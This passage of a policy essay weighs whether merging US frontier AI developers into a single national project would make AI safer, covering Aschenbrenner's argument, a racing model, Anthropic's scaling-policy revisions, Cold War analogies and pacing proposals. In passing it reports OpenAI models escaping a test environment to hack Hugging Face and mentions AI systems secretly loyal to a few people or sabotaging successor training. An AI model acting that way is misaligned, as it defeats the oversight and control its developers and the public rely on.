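# Would putting frontier AI into one government project make it safer?

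## What consolidation means and what is claimed for it

In debates about artificial intelligence, consolidation means reducing a country's leading AI developers to one project, whoever owns it. Writers on AI safety are most concerned with a single national project, in which the government directs one effort to build the most advanced systems and stops rival efforts at home. Supporters argue that this would be safer than leaving the work to competing companies. Most of the debate is about the United States, because most of the leading companies are American.

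Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer makes such a model in a training run, which uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the training. Lawmakers tend to define the frontier in law by the size of the training run. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

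Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. A US government document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

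A frontier developer, or lab, is an organization that trains frontier models. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its DeepMind unit; Meta; and SpaceX, which now makes Elon Musk's Grok models. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI. At Google and Meta, the lab is part of a far larger business whose products use its models, so a government that wanted to merge the labs would first have to separate some of them from their parent companies.

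### Who owns, who directs, and how many remain

People use "nationalization" for almost any strong government role in AI, which makes real disagreements hard to see. It helps to ask who owns the developers, who directs their frontier work, and how many developers remain.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who directs frontier work | Frontier developers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Private shareholders | The companies, within binding rules | Several |
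| Public laboratory beside private ones | The state owns only its own laboratory | Each developer for itself | Several, plus one |
| Soft nationalization | Mostly private shareholders | Companies, with growing state control | Usually several |
| Nationalization | The state, or owners who have lost control to it | The state | One or several |
| Consolidation | Anyone | Anyone | One |
| Single national project | The state or private shareholders | The state | One |

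Nationalization and consolidation can happen separately. A state could own five competing laboratories, or five companies could merge without any state ownership. Partial state ownership does even less to consolidate development, because a minority shareholder does not run the company and the number of developers stays the same. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) referred to nationalizing AI in its headline, though it attacked Trump's supporters for giving the federal government ownership stakes in private companies.

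A public laboratory adds a developer without removing any. The most often cited American precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that took charge of dams and power plants after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for the works at Muscle Shoals. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports calls for similar public management of computing capacity, electricity and data infrastructure. He also mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake. Golden shares are a pure form of soft nationalization, since the company keeps its owner and its competitors while the state has the final say on certain questions.

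Three harder cases test these distinctions.

Advocates of a national project like the defense-contractor model best. Boeing and Lockheed Martin belong to private shareholders, but the Pentagon sets the specifications and secrecy rules for their military work. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each worked on those terms, that would be soft nationalization, with three developers still competing for contracts. They would also have disputes with the Pentagon, as Anthropic did in 2026. If the same companies instead pooled their researchers and chips in a joint venture under one contract, with the Pentagon in charge and no rival allowed, that would be a single national project, even though the companies' ownership had not changed. Both arrangements fit the phrase "defense contractor", so a reader can learn very little from it about what someone is proposing.

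If Congress ordered the developers to merge into one company but left their shareholders in place, that would be consolidation without nationalization. It would end the domestic race, but a board that answers to investors would run the only American frontier developer, and the merger itself would not give officials a say over what that company trained. It would also not achieve the aim of anyone who wants consolidation in order to take profit out of AI.

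A government monopoly on large training runs looks like the mildest of the three on paper. A statute could bar anyone except a federal laboratory from training above some threshold, such as the Senate bill's 10²⁶ operations. Every company would survive and could go on selling smaller models or products built on the government's. This is legally a form of regulation, but it would create a single national project because only one body could train at the frontier. How long that lasted would depend on the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a fixed threshold would eventually let them legally match earlier frontier models, and the government would have to keep lowering it.

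### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

The standard argument for a single national project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a long series of essays in 2024. He sets it out in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. Put as numbered premises (the numbering is not his), it runs like this:

1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, by about 2030.
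2. Superintelligence will decide military power. A lead of months could settle a conflict, and by the early 2030s the whole existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete.
3. A weapon of that weight belongs under a democratic government with a tested chain of command. A chief executive who held it privately might be able to overthrow the state.
4. Companies cannot protect the weights from a foreign power that makes stealing them its first priority. Protection on that scale takes the intelligence agencies, severe vetting and monitoring of staff, and guarded data centers.
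5. Companies in competition may all rush through the most dangerous stage, and at least some will neglect safety. Spending the lead, which means using the time by which one is ahead to slow down and work on safety, would require them to coordinate.
6. Regulation is too slow for a period in which the situation changes every week and somebody must make grave decisions on ambiguous data.
7. Only the US government can pool Western talent and chips, lead an alliance of democracies, and offer other states a bargain under which they give up superintelligence projects of their own.
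8. So a government project is the best of a poor set of options.

Much of Aschenbrenner's case depends on his forecasts. If superintelligence is decades away, or matters less for war than he expects, his complaint that regulation is too slow loses most of its force. He accepts that regulation may suit a world in which AI develops more slowly. He also thinks the security problem alone is nearly enough to require a government project.

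These premises support deep government involvement more strongly than they support merging developers into one. Federal agencies could vet staff and guard data centers at three companies, though it would cost more than at one. A binding rule could make all developers slow down together, if regulators could act fast enough. Pooling talent and chips does require something like a merger, but pooling is mainly a way to go faster. It helps safety only if the people in charge use the extra lead to proceed more cautiously.

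Aschenbrenner is also deliberately vague about the form the project would take. He doubts that the military will employ the researchers directly and expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government. The labs would merge into it more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would fund it, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Once the dangerous period had passed, private companies would go back to developing civilian uses. In a footnote he grants that this is a remarkably private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

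"My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," he writes, meaning that he expects the project to happen whether or not anyone likes it. Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't show that the project would make AI safer. He also makes the normative claim, calling the project the only sane option, but says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for about $6,000 of federal money in the early days of atomic research.

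It is too early to judge the prediction. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations that might include autonomous hacking, and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). This was roughly the sort of demonstration he described, but no merger followed.

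The soft nationalization thesis, a competing forecast, fits the record so far somewhat better. It holds that the government will add controls on private labs one at a time as security worries grow, and will take the labs over outright only as a last resort. The possible controls include oversight of daily operations, limits on customers and computing power, staff vetting, secrecy for research, compulsory cybersecurity and public shareholdings. On this view, the Manhattan Project is a poor model because it did not have to absorb an industry with more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Seizing the labs would crash share prices, start years of litigation and go against a preference for private competition that US policymakers have held since the 1980s. It may also be unnecessary, because officials mostly want control over particular uses, such as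 cyber operations and weapons, and they can get that without owning the labs.

Critics of the thesis reply that it treats AI as a normal industry, and that a government that truly believed superintelligence was close and dangerous would find the money and the legal powers. This seems correct, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal. Both sides expect state control to grow. They disagree about how frightened Washington will become and how quickly, and nobody has a good method for predicting that.

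### Five claims about safety

Five separate claims about safety come out of this case and the writing around it:

- A project with no domestic rival would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety in order to get there first.
- A state can protect model weights from foreign intelligence services better than companies can.
- One developer with a clear lead could decide to spend it on safety work, where several would have to agree.
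- A public body does not have to earn revenue, so it could put the public before profit.
- Rival governments would find it easier to reach and check an agreement with one American project than with a crowd of companies.

Each of the five claims describes a freedom or capacity that a state project might have, but not how its leaders would use it. A project with no domestic competitor can slow down, but it can also speed up to compete with China. A body that needs no revenue may serve the public, or the ambitions of whoever appoints its director. All five claims therefore assume that a state project would in practice behave more safely than regulated private companies. Researchers have since contested several of the claims individually. One such group, Forethought, asked how a merger would affect racing.

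"Safety" has to cover at least three harms, because a project might reduce one and increase another. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily correct. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines it far more broadly, to include any system that deviates from its designers' rules, which would cover many everyday faults. Theft and misuse means that a foreign state, a criminal group or a customer gets hold of a dangerous capability and uses it. Abuse of power means that the people who legitimately command the system use it against everyone else. Aschenbrenner worries about this last harm when he imagines a chief executive with a superintelligence. The same worry applies to a president or a general, and security against theft does not protect against the people who already control the system. Lost jobs and weaker competition,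 which the same bill lists among "adverse AI incidents", are serious but fall outside this meaning of safety.

Everything also depends on the alternative. Aschenbrenner argues mainly against "startups" that develop superintelligence on their own, and against that opponent a state project has an easy time. The harder and fairer comparison is with several private developers under binding regulation. The companies themselves have sketched what that could involve. On November 30, 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that Congress consider these measures:

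- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits;
- outside evaluators who work inside the labs;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one;
- government authority to block training runs or releases.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. None of them asked for the labs to be merged.

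The United States has neither such a regime nor a national project, so both sides of the comparison are hypothetical, and it is easy to compare an ideal version of one unfairly with a realistic version of the other. Regulation also has faults. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, since large labs can absorb fixed compliance costs that small firms cannot. If he is right, strict rules would push the industry somewhat toward consolidation, though a handful of regulated developers is still far from a single developer.

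### Where US policy stands in December 2026

Federal policy rests on a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, and that Trump has called morally binding. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls that track what their models can do, form internal teams for this work, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to supervise the teams. After a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3, the White House said that the companies would have the internal team and the auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each company "will aim" to have its board committee review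 compliance by January 31 as well. Companies face no legal penalty for missing a deadline.

On October 4, Trump announced the government's own body for the subject, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from that meeting, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Michael is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to a White House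 account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation among the topics of the report that the Force owes Trump. The charter reportedly also raises the question of whether labs should have a legal duty to notify the government of security incidents. Such a duty would be a real step toward soft nationalization, but for now it is only a question. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

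The most drastic proposal in Congress would restrict AI development rather than move it into a national project. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Companies would also need a federal charter. Scripps News reports that, as a penalty, a company could lose its charter and have to hand its technology to the government to be destroyed, not run. Two bipartisan bills are narrower and propose ordinary regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act would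 require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.

The sponsors of the superintelligence ban wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won back Congress, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported, and in November Democrats won both chambers. The morning after the vote, Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, counted at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House. About a month later, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, put the Senate figure at 56. He thinks AI legislation can probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. A presidential veto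 is the bigger obstacle, because overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and at least 35 House Republicans. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage the technology and not restrain it. Wiblin expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models.

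No US government plan to merge the developers had come to light by early December 2026. Some commentators advocate outright nationalization, and others firmly oppose it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) ranks AI with weapons of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every revolution in information technology produces the same calls for central management or public ownership.

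The nearest thing to official interest is one clause of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, which people who cite it tend to overstate. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, require developers of advanced systems to take part, and fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. One of the program's eight tasks is to draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. The Secretary of Energy would present these options to Congress, which would have to pass another law to nationalize anything. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and will lapse unless it is enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

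## Competition between developers and what a merger changes

Racing pressure is the incentive to cut back on safety precautions that take time or reduce performance, because a rival may get there first. Speed is a poor sign of it, since a developer with more chips than anyone else can move fast and still run every test it planned, while a slower one may skip tests to keep up. A project with no rival may also hurry, for example because its director wants a result before an election, but that isn't racing pressure. Outsiders can rarely identify racing pressure, because they would have to know whether the developer would have taken a precaution without a close rival.

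Supporters of a merger argue that fewer developers would mean less of this pressure. That is true in a simple model of the race, but the argument is weaker when the model includes the other things a merger would change.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

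A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have settled on the same s, and one of them cuts its safety by a sliver, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win pays s on average and a rival's win pays s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing, and the expected gain is εse/μ. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and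 cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, nobody cuts corners at all.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and this is no longer worth the risk once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e. The leader therefore settles on Δ/e, which means it takes more risk when the runner-up is closer.

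With μ set to 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the whole range of possible capability. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Today's developers publish test scores and sell products that anyone can try, so they are probably closest to the last column.

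The rule that more teams mean more risk has one exception. When capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field can be safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win the race. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. By then the risk is only about 5% with either number of teams, so the exception is a weak argument for competition.

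Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but a merger can change how much the remaining teams dislike losing to each other. In the no-information formula, risk depends only on the product en, so halving the number of teams while doubling their enmity changes nothing. Suppose four American developers and one Chinese developer compete with e = 0.5. The Americans then merge into a national project, and both governments treat the race as a contest for supremacy, which raises e to 1. If nobody knows the teams' capabilities, the risk falls from 60% to 50%. If everyone knows them, it stays at about 67%. The inputs are invented, but they show how a merger could remove most of the competitors while reducing the risk little or not at all.

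In the model, merging all the world's teams into one brings the risk to zero. This is the model's least informative result, because it follows from the assumptions that any team can be completely safe if it accepts a lower score and that competition is the only reason not to. The model leaves out incompetence, political deadlines and honest mistakes about what is safe. It also leaves out the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the least cautious of many independent actors to decide for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some other simplifications: real teams know each other's capabilities only vaguely, dislike some rivals more than others, are unsure how safe they are, and adjust to each other over time. The model is good evidence that rivalry can push careful people into taking risks, but it cannot be evidence that a monopoly would be safe, because it assumes that from the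 start.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that competitors affect its safety decisions, something companies seldom admit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The natural reading was that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment.

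Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. Overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits unconditionally only to the first.

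Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix on competitors, which shows how directly the remaining promises depend on them. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily wait.

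This looks a lot like the public-information case of the model, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead. It also helps the argument for a merger, because Anthropic is in effect promising to be more cautious if it has no close rival. A national project would have no close rival only if foreign developers were also well behind.

Competition was only part of the explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Its later requirements included protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without something like a pause, perhaps one lasting years. Staff knew that declaring a model over the threshold could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude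 that models were still below it. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because in principle it was already conditional on competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the first version, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any developer that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and weaken them if others lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund found the update worrying at first, but came to think that honesty about the constraint was better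 than a promise nobody would keep.

Some people had relied on that promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Karnofsky told another critic that he had always expected large revisions.

This is decent evidence that expectations about rivals changed what a leading developer was willing to promise. It isn't evidence that those expectations led Anthropic to release an unsafe model. The company's word also isn't enough to establish its motive, because believing that competitors would have carried on is convenient for a company when a pause would be expensive.

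The same policy provides the best evidence for the opposite effect, which people in the field call a race to the top. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original in 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the idea. The policy also led Anthropic's staff to develop filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies introduced similar ones. Anthropic could do all this alone at reasonable cost, but it doubts that the same will be true of the safeguards it once planned for more capable models.

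This suggests that competition raises safety standards when precautions are visible and take little time or money, and lowers them when precautions take a lot of either. Unfortunately, the precautions that make people want a national project, including long delays, are of the second kind.

### Rivalry inside one government

A merger would end competition between American companies, but teams or agencies could then compete for the same money, chips or mission. Two cases from the early Cold War are good examples, because the United States government already controlled the whole field in both.

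Until 1952 the United States had one laboratory designing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller wanted a hydrogen bomb sooner than Los Alamos seemed likely to deliver one, and he campaigned for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the idea, but Teller found supporters in Congress and the Air Force. The commission relented when the Air Force began exploring a laboratory of its own, and Livermore opened in September 1952.

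Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb two months later, without needing Livermore's help. Livermore tested its first two devices in the spring of 1953, and both produced far smaller explosions than their designers had predicted. Livermore survived anyway, and for decades the two laboratories competed to design warheads for the armed services.

The state monopoly on weapons design stayed a single project for less than ten years. No private company had challenged Los Alamos, but fear of the Soviet Union created pressure that Teller, a dissatisfied scientist with influential friends, used to get a rival lab set up at home. An AI project would have plenty of people like Teller, since researchers who used to run competing labs would have to accept one director's view of which approach should get the chips.

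The missile programs are a case of rivalry between agencies. In November 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved two missiles with a range of roughly 1,500 miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. Wernher von Braun's group in Alabama was developing Jupiter, at first together with the Navy. The two missiles did nearly the same job, and each service wanted to operate such missiles as well as develop them. A year later Wilson tried to settle this by giving the Air Force control of all land-based missiles of that range, but the Army went on developing Jupiter even though it would never operate it. Both missiles failed on their first launches in early 1957. The Pentagon had still not chosen between them when the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit that October, and it then ordered both into production.

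Wilson could have cancelled either missile, an authority that nobody has over OpenAI's and Google's projects, but he and his successor found it easier to pay for both. After Sputnik frightened the public, foreign competition made it harder to eliminate domestic competition. Supporters of a single AI project expect roughly the opposite effect.

I would not push these cases too far as evidence about safety.

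The clearest harm from the missile rivalry was duplicated work, and neither history shows that competition caused an accident. Rivals inside a government also have less to lose than companies do, since the losing team usually keeps its jobs and pensions. A common superior can impose the same safety tests on both. The two weapons laboratories also became useful reviewers of each other's designs, because each had staff who could find the other's mistakes. Still, the cases show that common ownership and a common enemy are not enough to stop people racing each other.

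### Forethought's verdict

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects together in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call it a rough research note and mainly conclude that nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good. Their best guess is that centralizing would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate too much power.

They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams could still race inside the project and regulation could restrain separate developers. Competition also gives developers reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The last reason is the weakest for catastrophic risks, because a customer can notice that a chatbot gives bad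 advice but can hardly judge whether it would help sabotage its successor's training.

On racing with China, they think the effect could go either way. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and so allow a slower pace later. Several things could cancel this out:

- China might centralize too, and might do it faster or more efficiently.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.
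- China might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.
- A government that had created the project in order to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

Hadshar and Davidson are similarly unsure about theft. A single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but thieves would also try harder.

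Their verdict therefore rests mainly on the concentration of power. With competitors gone, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. These changes would make a coup easier, including one that used AI systems secretly loyal to a few people. Good design could reduce the danger, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But the project's leaders could later stop sharing, whereas competing developers have to share their products to survive. They have seen no good enough plan for stopping a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

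They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable, which if true would make the question pointless. Rising training costs favour fewer developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs. They think rules could stop a leader from dominating the field, for instance by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computation used for its best one. Governments can also get deeply involved through contracts without merging the developers.

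Hadshar and Davidson thought it fairly feasible to regulate racing between Western developers, though they admitted that good regulation is hard in so young a field. They list this among the ways they might be wrong, and events since 2024 bear on it most. By February 2026 Anthropic was complaining that government action on AI safety had been slow and that safety had little traction in Washington. At the end of 2026 the country still relies on a voluntary accord. If effective regulation never comes, a merger looks better by comparison.

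Washington's failure to regulate strengthens the case for a merger only somewhat because, as Forethought points out, good versions of both regulated competition and a national project depend on the US government doing a good job. A Congress that can't pass an audit requirement would also have to write the project's charter, and an administration that dislikes restraining AI would appoint its director. Someone who argues for a merger because Washington has failed to regulate needs to explain why it would do better at running a national project, which is harder, though a government could conceivably be bad at regulating and good at running things.

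The choice also depends on how a reader weighs the risk of misaligned AI against the risk of concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. A reader who puts it at 50% could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. But accepting that would make sense only if the merger reduced racing overall, including with China, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt. They also expect the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the choice between the two. If several developers remain, one of their suggestions is to require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system.

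### Rules and agreed pacing

A binding rule can have the same effect as a merger in the racing model. With five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, each team left alone chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an expected payoff of 0.04. A rule that forces all five to adopt complete safety leaves each team's chance of winning at one in five but raises its expected payoff to 0.20, so every team should welcome the rule.

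Competition between developers helps to explain why people at the labs have started to ask for a way to slow down. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (The Next Web). Amodei and two of his Anthropic co-founders signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, rather than a slowdown itself. They accept that no lab can realistically slow down alone, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Altman said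 that OpenAI helped to shape the statement's wording.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further, arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees have, whatever other developers did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Agreement with authoritarian governments would come last and be much harder. Altman promised to adopt the first step at OpenAI. Musk also endorsed the idea, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new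 capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave most of the pressure to race in place, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

An Axios headline called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that all of them would prefer joint restraint but each is better off breaking it. If so, a voluntary agreement could work, provided that each lab could check on the others. Karnofsky thinks the comparison is wrong. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of them as an opportunity. He wrote that in February, before the letter and before Altman and Musk responded to Amodei, and public support for pacing has since become much broader. But endorsing a slowdown is easy until someone has to stop a training run. A voluntary agreement also doesn't bind companies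 that refuse to join, which is why Amodei himself considers regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

A voluntary agreement could also violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products can look like a promise to restrict output. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected this justification. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the labs discuss joint limits on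 the pace of development.

Critics distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself. *The American Conservative* predicts a cartel and shares David Sacks's worry that regulation would favour the large labs.

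These are fair objections to a private agreement, since companies that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop could easily move on to prices and customers. A narrow waiver, with officials present and a published record, would reduce that danger. A law would avoid it, because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves if Congress imposed the waiting period between models that Amodei suggested in November.

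The cartel objection applies to a merger too, because a merger would remove competition completely, while an agreement on pace would remove only part of it. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so Congress would probably have to pass an exemption for a merger of private companies too.

The advantage of a single project over regulation is enforcement. A director can see what each team is doing and order it to stop, while a regulator has to find out first and may then face a lawsuit. This matters most when safety is hard to measure, as it is now. Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell from its own tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. But a director would have to rely on the same tests, run by teams with their own reasons to report good news. A regulator could see much of what a director sees if its evaluators had the same access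 as employees, and several developers would still be watching each other for mistakes. Neither a domestic merger nor domestic regulation would bind a Chinese developer.

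## Protecting model weights from state-backed theft

A Chinese developer that had fallen behind could catch up by stealing a finished American model. Such a theft would harm safety because the thief would have the model without the precautions around it, and the American developer would lose the lead it might have used to slow down.

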